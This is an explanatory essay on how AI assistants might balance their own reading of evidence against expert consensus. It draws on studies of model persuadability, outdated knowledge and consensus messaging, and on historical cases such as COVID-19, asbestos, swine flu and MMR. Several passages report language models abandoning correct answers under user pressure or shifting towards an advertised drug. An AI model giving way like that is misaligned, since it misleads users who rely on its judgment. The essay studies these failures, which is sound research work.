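Text that a model has just read can change its answer a great deal. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to take a side on public controversies. They worded the questions neutrally and used arguments that people had written for the Encyclopaedia Britannica's debate site. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and the other four on the ten most divisive. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, are now old.

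Without reading any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one issue on which a single contrary argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, after reading only criticisms of it, but opposed it only 6.7% of the time when one argument in favour was added.

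These questions have no agreed answers, so the test can't show whether the models were gullible or reasonably open-minded. It also didn't measure whether good arguments persuaded the models more than bad ones. But it shows that an assistant that weighs the evidence itself can reach opposite conclusions depending on which pages its search returns. An assistant should therefore tell the user what it read and, when it finds a worrying study, search for replies to it.

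Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83% of trials when it had no arguments to read. It stopped declining on such topics once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. An assistant that looks neutral when it answers from memory may therefore take sides after it searches for information.

Some influences on models' answers, such as advertising, are harder to defend as open-mindedness. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An advertisement is very weak evidence that a drug suits a particular patient, so the answers of an assistant that weighs evidence properly should hardly have changed.

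*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 small open models on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose expert authors rate their confidence in each finding. The models had to say whether the experts' confidence in each claim was very high, high, medium or low. In some versions of the question, a user insisted on a rating far from the correct one.

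How much accuracy fell depended on the kind of pressure. Without pressure, Mistral-7B picked the right rating for 52.9% of the claims, but when the user said that several researchers disagreed, it was right on only 4.3%. The same appeal to authority lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but a sceptical "are you sure?" lowered it to 14.7%. The next table shows how often four models were right under the appeal to authority as they were given more of the report.

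| Model | Claim only | With the evidence | With evidence and research gaps | With the authors' explanation of their confidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Evidence made two of the models harder to sway and the other two easier. Telling Llama and Gemma about gaps in the research made them even easier to sway, perhaps because the gaps gave them a reason to agree with the user. The authors' explanation of their confidence helped all four models, but it generally contained the right answer, and the models still got at least 41% of the claims wrong.

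These figures probably exaggerate the problem for current assistants. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had to answer with a single letter. The user also told them to "rate it accordingly", so some of what looks like weak judgment may be the models following that instruction.

The study's results support deferring to experts on settled questions, because a statement of expert confidence best protected models from being swayed by a user who brought no new evidence. The results also show a risk in separate reporting, since a list of what scientists don't know can by itself mislead models and perhaps people. An assistant should therefore put the list next to a statement of how confident the experts are overall. That isn't possible for the additive yet, since no expert group has rated the evidence. The assistant would have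 to hold to its own estimate unless the user offered a new study or a better argument.

### Outdated facts

Researchers call it a *knowledge conflict* when a model has contradictory information. According to a survey that Triedman and Shmatikov summarise, a document can contradict what the model learned in training, two documents can contradict each other, or the model can have learned two incompatible things. They also describe ConflictBank, a 2024 study that tested models on 533,000 claims paired with evidence. The models readily accepted information from documents but preferred documents that agreed with what they had already learned. A preprint with evidence that an additive is harmful would therefore be at a disadvantage if the model had learned from years of text saying the additive was safe.

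Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied conflicts within a model's own memory. They collected 8,746 cases where one person replaced another in a post, such as head of government, chief executive or head coach, and asked four small open models who held the post. Each model gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one 53% or 54% of the time.

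Sometimes the model had learned the newer name but still favoured the old one. Among the cases where a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date, 4% to 10% were of this kind. Adding a date to the question, as in "As of 2024, who is...", recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of them. Copying part of the model's internal state from the dated question into the undated one also switched the answer in 72% to 85% of them.

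Conflicts of this kind explain only a minority of the outdated answers. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the older name in more than half of all cases, but these conflicts made up only about 7% of all cases. In many of the others, the model may never have learned the newer name properly, and adding a date to the question can't fix that. The researchers also couldn't reliably detect which answers the model gave despite having learned a newer fact.

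Medical knowledge is harder to keep current than a list of office-holders, because a treatment's reputation seldom changes on a particular day. Vladika and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned slightly towards outdated Cochrane verdicts, which suggests a similar problem in medicine. Outdated knowledge undermines deference to experts as much as direct assessment of the evidence, since the assistant may report a consensus that experts have abandoned. Adding the date to the question and searching for recent reviews are easy precautions, but they aren't sufficient, because products tested in SciConBench contradicted some recent reviews that were available online. The assistant should also give the date of the newest review it found, so that the user can see how old the reported view is.

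### Judging safety research

Some questions have no database or systematic review to check answers against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers felt strongly confident in their scores.

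Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models' scores could have come from guessing, and 92 pairs are too few to say much about which model is best.

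A pick by one of these models is only weak evidence about which proposal is better. If the two proposals seem equally good beforehand, a choice by a judge who is right 60% of the time shifts the odds by about 1.8 decibans, compared with 5.2 for a judge who is right 77% of the time. "Right" here means matching experienced researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. That standard is itself shaky, because the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases.

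Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how closely each one answered it. For now, an assistant asked which line of safety research is more promising should mainly report what experienced researchers think and where they disagree. It can add its own arguments, but its preference between two proposals deserves very little weight.

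### When a model's own reading deserves weight

Some parts of an assistant's answer deserve more trust than others. A user can rely fairly heavily on points that are easy to check, such as whether the agency's statement mentions the additive study. The view that this alarm is weaker than another deserves moderate trust if the assistant has ranked similar alarms well in the past. The estimate of one in eight deserves less, at least until the developer has compared such estimates with what later happened. A verdict that contradicts a recent systematic review deserves almost no trust unless the assistant can point to a newer study or a specific error the reviewers missed.

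Besides giving the additive an invented name, a developer could repeat the assessment with the studies in a different order or with the user's opinion removed. If the estimate varies from 5% to 30%, the assistant should give the whole range or no number. A stable estimate can still be wrong, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

None of these tests measured how often a model is right when it disagrees with experts, which an assistant would need to know before overruling them. SciConBench counts every contradiction of a Cochrane review as an error, the climate study treats the authors' ratings as correct, and TASTE uses researchers' preferences as its standard. A model would lose marks on all three for being right where the experts were wrong, so the tests can show that models fall short of experts but not that they do better.

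A developer could test this on questions where Cochrane changed its verdict after the model's knowledge cutoff. It would give the model only the studies available before the change and count how often the model anticipated the new verdict. It would also count how often the model wrongly rejected verdicts that later reviews upheld. If 90% of Cochrane's verdicts are right, there are nine sound verdicts for every wrong one, so the first rate would have to be more than nine times the second for overruling Cochrane to correct more errors than it introduces. The developer would need to wait for enough verdicts to change, and a good result for medical treatments might not carry over to food additives or AI.

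## Warnings that come before experts agree

Some people warned of real dangers years before experts agreed, and others raised false alarms. Officials were slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air and that asbestos kills. In 1976, the US government prepared for a swine flu pandemic that never came, and a 1998 study wrongly led parents to fear the MMR vaccine. Old cases like these are a good test of how an assistant should answer, but hindsight makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. A fair test would use only the evidence available on a chosen date. The assistants' answers in these four cases are invented.

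### COVID-19 in March 2020

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on social media. The notice, *COVID-19 is NOT airborne* (2020), said that the virus spreads mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. A blog post from that month, *Why wearing masks are important* (2020), reproduces WHO's advice that people without symptoms didn't need a medical mask, because there was no evidence that masks protect healthy people.

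The evidence was less clear than the notice. WHO summarised it a day later in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission, and two studies had not found the virus in air samples from places where patients were being treated. In a laboratory, the virus had survived for up to three hours in an aerosol, a mist of particles small enough to float. However, the researchers had made the aerosol with a powerful machine that doesn't reproduce a human cough. WHO called for more studies.

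None of this ruled out airborne spread. Investigators who mostly trace close contacts will find few infections among other people, and air samples can miss a virus at low concentrations. Official positions also differed. WHO recommended precautions against airborne spread only for hospital procedures that create aerosols, while the US and European disease control agencies recommended them for all care of COVID-19 patients. Those two agencies may simply have been more cautious, but an assistant that deferred to officials would still have had to choose between their advice and WHO's.

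Suppose a user asked on 30 March whether to wear a mask in shops. An assistant that deferred to WHO would have said, "No. COVID-19 isn't airborne, and healthy people don't need masks." An assistant that neutrally listed the different views would have added that some scientists disagreed, which wouldn't have helped the user decide. An assistant that weighed the evidence well could have said, "Nobody knows yet how much this virus spreads through the air, and the evidence that it doesn't is weak. I suggest meeting people outdoors or opening a window. Hospitals are short of medical masks, so I'd leave those to them, but a cloth one might help." If it also reported WHO's position separately, it would have told the user that WHO disagreed, and that WHO had expressed less certainty in its brief than in its public notice.

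In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace specialists' mistake about airborne transmission to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. For the next fifty years, specialists thought airborne spread was unimportant for every major respiratory disease. A real model trained on their textbooks would probably have shared their error.

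WHO said in April 2021 that aerosols were important, but its website did not clearly state that the virus was airborne until December 2021, 21 months after the notice. Several of Jimenez's co-authors had argued publicly for airborne spread, so the paper's dates are more reliable than its account of why WHO resisted. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also concluded that Britain's first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact. The inquiry now recommends a cautious approach to the risk of transmission, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026).

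### Asbestos in 1907

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The committee still did not add the disease to the list of those for which workers could claim compensation.

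A textile worker who asked about the dust in 1907 would therefore have had as evidence an inspector's observations, one post-mortem and one man's memory. Nobody had compared asbestos workers with other workers, and tuberculosis was so common that it could have killed some of the nine. Murray thought the disease was becoming less likely because factories were controlling the dust better.

An assistant that deferred to officials would have said that the government recognised no disease caused by asbestos, which the worker could easily have taken as reassurance. One that weighed the evidence could have said, "This dust probably damages the lungs, though I can't tell you how often. I suggest staying out of the worst of it if you can, and asking your employer for better ventilation."

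That answer would have been right about scarring but would have omitted mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades after exposure. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected mesothelioma to kill many thousands of Europeans over the next fifty years. The agency's *Conclusions* accepts that people sometimes could not have foreseen the consequences of failing to regulate.

Britain did not ban white asbestos until 1999, and ignorance explains less and less of the delay in the later years. The Environment Agency thinks a lack of political will mattered even more in its case histories than a lack of trusted information. A better-informed assistant could have warned individual workers, but the law might not have changed much sooner.

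### Swine flu in March 1976

Early in 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new influenza virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population.

According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), the government's advisers knew from blood tests that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. They also knew that nobody under 50 had antibodies to it, but health officials had found no cases in the surrounding communities. David Sencer had been head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which proposed the vaccination program. According to the US health department's *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, scientists had concluded from experience that a new strain always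 caused a pandemic. However, they had good records of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

The advisers agreed on what to do but not on how likely a pandemic was. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's history of the episode, reports that most members of the CDC's vaccine committee put the chance between 2% and 20% but did not tell one another. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who was also at the meeting, thought a pandemic very likely. Sencer then wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" and gave no number.

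In another chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg explain how such an agreement can hide disagreement. One expert may expect a mild pandemic, while another thinks a pandemic is unlikely but would be severe. Both can vote for vaccination without finding out that they disagree.

An assistant that deferred to these experts would have said, "There is a strong possibility of a pandemic, and the government's advisers want everyone vaccinated." Many users would have taken this to mean that a pandemic was likely. An assistant that weighed the evidence could have said, "A pandemic is possible but unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten. The vaccine won't be ready for months, so you don't have to decide yet. I'd be much more worried if the virus turned up outside Fort Dix." Under separate reporting, the assistant would also have said that the advisers recommended vaccination but had not published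 a probability.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, had a similar idea about waiting. He asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storing it, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and influenza could spread through a city in that time.

The CDC began mass vaccination that autumn, although no second outbreak had occurred, and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. It stopped in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give the rate as one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. Nobody could have known about this risk in March, because such a rare side effect shows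 up only after very many people have been vaccinated.

The pandemic never came, but that doesn't show that the estimate of "one chance in ten" was wrong. Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact.

### The MMR vaccine in March 1998

In February 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study in which Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The researchers suggested a link but did not claim to have proved one. Health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine strongly.

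A parent deciding in March 1998 whether to give a child the MMR vaccine had no large study to consult, but simple arithmetic would have helped. Suppose that 600,000 British children have the vaccine each year, that one in 1,000 of them (600) develops autism, and that parents first notice the signs at some point in a two-year period around the age of vaccination. Even if the vaccine has no effect, about 600 × 2/104, or 12 families a year, will notice the signs in the two weeks after the injection. These round figures are invented, but they show that a specialist clinic could easily have found 12 such children by chance.

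Deference would have worked well here: "Health agencies recommend the vaccine." With direct assessment, the assistant could have given the same advice and explained it: "I recommend having your child vaccinated. The study has only 12 children and no comparison group, and autism often becomes noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine. Measles is a known danger." With separate reporting, the assistant would have given both the agencies' position and this explanation. Neutral listing would have done the most harm, because "Some doctors report a link with autism, while health agencies say the vaccine is safe" makes 12 case histories sound as strong as years of experience with the vaccine.

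Large studies, beginning in 1999, found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, and *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010. The journalist Brian Deer later showed that Wakefield had misreported the children's medical histories. No one could have discovered that by reading the paper in 1998, and an assistant that assesses a study from its text is equally vulnerable to fraud. It would have been right about MMR only because the study, even if accurate, was too weak to justify refusing the vaccine.

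### How often early warnings are right

Neither the four famous cases nor the European Environment Agency's larger collection can show how often early warnings turn out to be true. For the 2001 volume, the agency chose 14 well-known hazards. *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors then asked specialists when the first credible scientific warning had appeared and what the authorities had done about it. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors chose topics with the help of an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for environmental and occupational health. Most of the cases in both volumes are *false negatives*, real dangers that the authorities failed to act on.

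Researchers who start from a proven hazard will nearly always find someone who warned about it, but they will miss the warnings about things that proved harmless. Suppose people issued 1,000 early warnings and 100 were right. A book about 14 of those 100 would make early warnings look completely reliable, even though 900 of the 1,000 were wrong.

The editors knew that false alarms were missing. While preparing the first volume, they asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in their chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

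| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The count doesn't establish that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", as PreventionWeb claimed when it announced the volume. More than a third of the cases are unresolved, and MMR is excluded from the four false alarms only because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Most of the 88 cases also came from a few critics of regulation, whose lists included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, so the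 count is better evidence of those critics' reliability than of the reliability of warnings in general.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count in a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) disputed it in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating unclear statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

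The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 were valid and 13, or 42%, were not. False alarms make up only 4.5% of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, or 12.5% of the 32 they judged either real or false. Neither collection shows how likely the next preprint about a food additive is to be right, because such books include only warnings that attracted a lot of attention.

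Mazur also looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than from a campaign group or government official, and more often appeared when the news wasn't already full of health scares. The amount of media hype made no difference. These signs can help an assistant form a first estimate, but they are unreliable in single cases. For example, Wakefield was working at a London teaching hospital when he published his false warning about the MMR vaccine in a leading journal.

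A false alarm can also be a reasonable response to the evidence. The US government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism that causes these cancers in rats doesn't appear to apply to humans.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide whether to accept a hypothesis from the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A drug maker should be much surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than a belt buckle maker should be that its buckles have no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

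In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make during a study. In research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists disagreed about which growths in rats' livers counted as tumours. Counting the borderline ones could lead to needless regulation, while ignoring them could hide a real danger. The researchers who studied the additive likewise had to choose which test results counted as early signs of kidney damage.

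Inductive risk explains why equally weak evidence can justify opening a window but not refusing a vaccine. Opening a window does almost no harm if the virus turns out not to be airborne, but refusing a vaccine that turns out to be safe leaves a child unprotected from measles for no reason.

Critics object that this mixes value judgments with statements of fact. If an assistant calls the additive "harmful" partly because missing a real danger would be terrible, the user can't tell how much of the statement reflects the evidence and how much the assistant's priorities. Something similar may have happened in 2020. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the cost of protecting people against airborne infection may have contributed to officials' reluctance to accept that COVID-19 was airborne. If so, the statement that the virus was "NOT airborne" partly reflected a judgment about what hospitals could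 afford, though some people read it as a finding about the virus.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. MacGillivray (2019) similarly criticises the argument from inductive risk and defends value-neutral risk assessment. Rudner had already considered Jeffrey's reply. He said that a scientist who states a probability of 12% is accepting the hypothesis that 12% is the right figure, and still has to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. How the borderline tumours in Douglas's example are classified would also affect the figure.

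Stating a probability therefore makes value judgments easier to see, though it doesn't remove them all. If the assistant's estimate for the additive is 8% when it ignores borderline kidney results and 15% when it counts them, it can give both figures. The officials of 1976 preferred not to give probabilities. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, Sencer was proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, and scientists considered such numbers unprofessional. But giving numbers would have revealed that the advisers disagreed and led them to ask one another why.

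### When a warning is worth giving

The assistant still has to decide which dangers to mention, and there the cost of a mistake should count. Let *p* be the probability that a claimed harm is real, *L* the loss that a warning would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of giving the warning, including needless worry and whatever people give up because of it. A warning is worth giving when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

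With a loss of 50 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The next table applies it to the claim about the food additive and two other invented claims.

| Claim | Probability of harm | Expected loss averted | Worth raising unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The additive damages kidneys | 12% | 6 | Yes |
| A new sweetener damages the liver | 3% | 1.5 | Yes |
| A dye in packaging causes asthma | 1% | 0.5 | No |

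The threshold determines which risks the assistant mentions, but it shouldn't change the probabilities it reports. The assistant should describe the sweetener as having "about a 3% chance" of causing harm, even though that is enough to justify a warning. If a user has severe asthma, the loss from the dye might be 200 instead of 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. The assistant should then mention the dye, but still say the chance of harm is 1%. If it called the danger "likely" because the stakes were high, it would count the stakes twice, since the user will also consider them when deciding what to do. If a user asks about the dye directly, the assistant should answer even if the risk is below the threshold.

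The harm a warning does depends on how people respond. Suppose parents who hear a warning about MMR refuse the vaccine, and the resulting risk of measles raises that harm from 1 to 20. With a loss of 50, the threshold for warning would be a 40% probability that the claim is true, far more than 12 case histories could support.

The same calculation can be applied to swine flu. Ford asked Congress for $135 million. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the 1968 pandemic in the United States at $3.9 billion and that of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion. If vaccination had prevented all of such a loss, the threshold would have been about 3.5% or 1.9%, and if it had prevented half, about 7% or 4%. Most of the advisers' private estimates were between 2% and 20%, so paying for the programme was defensible on what they knew in March, though an adviser whose estimate was near 2% had little reason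 to support it. The calculation leaves out inflation and side effects.

The advisers did not reason this way. Reuel Stallones, a public health dean on the committee, compared four outcomes: a programme or no programme, with or without a pandemic. He saw avoidable harm to health in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme. His comparison assumes that vaccinating everyone has no cost, which makes the threshold zero. David Mathews, the health secretary, reached the same conclusion for political reasons. According to *Cooper Endorses*, another chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's history, Mathews thought any probability above zero was enough, because voters would not forgive a government that had decided not to try. With a threshold of zero, the decision is the same whether the probability is 2% or 20%.

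### Many warnings, most of them false

A low threshold produces mostly false warnings when an assistant applies it to many claims. Suppose 1,000 claims pass the 2% threshold and their average probability is 5%. About 50 will be true and 950 false. The warnings are still worth giving, because the 50 true ones avert a loss of 2,500, while all 1,000 together cause a loss of 1,000. The false ones needn't be errors either, as long as the assistant says each claim has a 5% chance of being true instead of calling all 1,000 substances dangerous.

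This calculation assumes that people heed every warning. They may stop paying attention after hundreds of false ones, and repeated changes of advice may also reduce their trust, an effect researchers have studied in experiments. If people heed fewer than 40% of the warnings, the warnings avert a loss of less than 1,000 and do more harm than good.

One solution is for the assistant to volunteer only the strongest claims and discuss the rest when users ask. If the 100 strongest have an average probability of 20%, they include about 20 of the 50 real dangers. Giving those warnings causes a loss of 100 and would avert a loss of 1,000 if users heeded them all, so they are worth giving as long as users heed more than 10% of them. But the assistant would mention the other 30 real dangers only to users who ask.

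A low threshold for warnings also requires the assistant to estimate small probabilities accurately. In tests on biological hypotheses, every model overreacted to new findings. If an assistant does the same with reports of harm, it may assign a 3% probability to claims that are true only 1% of the time. Each warning would then prevent an expected loss of 0.5 but cause a loss of 1, even though the assistant would calculate that the warning was worthwhile.

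## How people respond to being told what experts agree on

Users may learn what experts think about a danger without changing their own minds about it. Psychologists have studied both effects in experiments on *consensus messaging*, which means telling people how many experts accept a claim in order to change their beliefs. The most common message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

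### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed the *gateway belief model* to explain how a message about expert agreement could work. Suppose Ruth thinks only 70% of climate scientists blame humans for global warming.

1. She reads that the figure is 97% and raises her estimate of the agreement.
2. More experts accept the claim than she had thought, so she becomes more confident that warming is happening and that humans are causing it. She also worries about it more.
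3. Her stronger belief and greater worry make her more likely to support public action, such as a carbon tax.

Ruth's estimate of the agreement is the "gateway", because the message affects everything else through it. Each step passes on only part of the change. Suppose the message raises people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much people differ from one another. If each standard deviation of perceived agreement adds 0.2 of belief, and each standard deviation of belief adds 0.4 of support, then support rises by

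$$0.47 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04$$

standard deviations. The 0.2 and 0.4 are invented, but the 0.47 comes from a real experiment.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports that experiment, which had 10,527 participants. Before reading any message, they underestimated the 97% agreement by an average of 12 percentage points, with country averages ranging from about 8 points in Germany to 21 in China. The researchers then showed some participants the 97% message and others a control message. The last column of the table converts each effect into the chance that a random reader of the 97% message scores higher than a random member of the control group. A chance of 50% would mean no effect.

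| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 63% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 53% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message corrected people's beliefs about expert opinion much more than it changed their own opinions. A third group also read that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference. Both messages worked better on people who hadn't heard them before and on those who had underestimated the agreement most, including people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists. The participants were volunteers and 68% had a university degree, so many probably already accepted human-caused warming and their opinions couldn't change much.

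*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the whole chain fits the data, including a rise in support for public action. This is compatible with the 27-country result, because an effect of 0.04 is so small that researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it directly. The combined analysis instead estimates the effect from the links in the chain.

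The weakness of that method is that researchers can randomly assign who reads the message but not who believes it. People who trust scientists may be quicker both to accept the 97% figure and to believe in human-caused warming, which would make the second link look stronger than it is. Earlier evidence had the same problem. Van der Linden (2021) cites a review of 30 studies in which perceived agreement was the third-largest psychological predictor of belief in climate change, but people may also assume that experts share their own beliefs.

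### Why the effect is hard to see outside the laboratory

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has criticised this research on two grounds. According to *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels* (Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues, 2018), his first objection was that Americans became no more likely to believe in human-caused warming between 2003 and 2013. During those years, researchers published six studies showing high agreement among scientists, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached a wide audience. Kahan concluded that the laboratory results don't carry over to the real world.

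Harris and colleagues reply that public belief has risen since 2010. That weakens Kahan's argument but doesn't show that consensus messages caused the rise. A better reply is that the expected effect is small. A change of 0.1 standard deviations would move at most about four people in 100 from disbelief to belief. If only half the public heard the message, that would fall to about two in 100, which an ordinary opinion poll could easily miss.

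Outside the laboratory, people also hear claims that contradict the consensus. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment in which participants read a consensus message and then misinformation about climate change. The misinformation lowered their estimates of scientific agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief that the climate is changing. An assistant that reports a consensus once may therefore have little lasting effect on someone who reads denials of it every day.

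Kahan's second criticism is based on a reanalysis of the data from van der Linden's original 2015 experiment. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), Kahan found that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argues that a badly specified statistical model had hidden this. The 27-country experiment, which compared its groups directly, found a small effect on belief, which partly answers Kahan's criticism, but its result on support for action matched his.

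### What agreement suggests about the experts

A consensus message also changes what people think of the experts. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 2,545 US survey participants to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming. At each level, participants rated their own belief in it and the skill and bias of the scientists on each side.

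Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points out of 100 for each extra percentage point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. They also rated the scientists who accepted human-caused warming as both more skilled and more biased. Miller argues that either knowledge or a shared bias can explain a consensus, so both reactions make sense. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changed views of the scientists account for about 45% of the message's effect on belief. This share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its size is uncertain.

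For 26% of participants, higher agreement among experts lowered belief on average, and 54% lowered their belief when agreement rose from 97% to 99%. Random variation could explain most of the 54%. Two more points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, so if people's answers vary a little at random, nearly half will fall anyway. Some participants may also have found 99% suspicious, which would fit Dellsén's argument that a little dissent makes a consensus more convincing.

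Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph about the long history of climate science. It raised belief in human-caused warming by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the percentage, even though it did not discuss how likely such warming is. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect. If toxicologists had tested the food additive for decades, an assistant might therefore persuade more people by describing those tests than by giving a higher percentage.

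Users also have to trust whoever reports the agreement. Harris and colleagues note that a reader who sees the 97% figure in their paper is getting it third hand, because scientists stated their views, one team counted them, and another team quoted the count. An assistant that repeats the figure adds another step and could misquote it. One remedy is to show people individual opinions. Harris and colleagues displayed pictures of 100 fictional experts, ten at a time, each agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. They found some evidence that this worked better than stating a percentage, but in only one of their two experiments. An assistant could do something similar by linking to three toxicologists' published comments on a study, provided it didn't choose only those who agreed with one another.

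### When experts don't yet agree

Most of this research concerns questions that experts have settled. The University of Cambridge's *Gateway Belief Model* lists related experiments on vaccines and COVID-19 policies, but its list is mainly about climate change. Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree, and telling them about the consensus works by correcting that mistake. For a new risk, an accurate message may have to lower people's estimate of how far experts agree.

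Percentages can also mislead when few experts have studied the question. An assistant reporting the invented poll described earlier could truthfully say either "85% of toxicologists think the additive is harmless" or "60% of the toxicologists who have read the study are worried". Neither the 27-country experiment nor Orchinik's tested whether people notice how many of the experts have studied the evidence.

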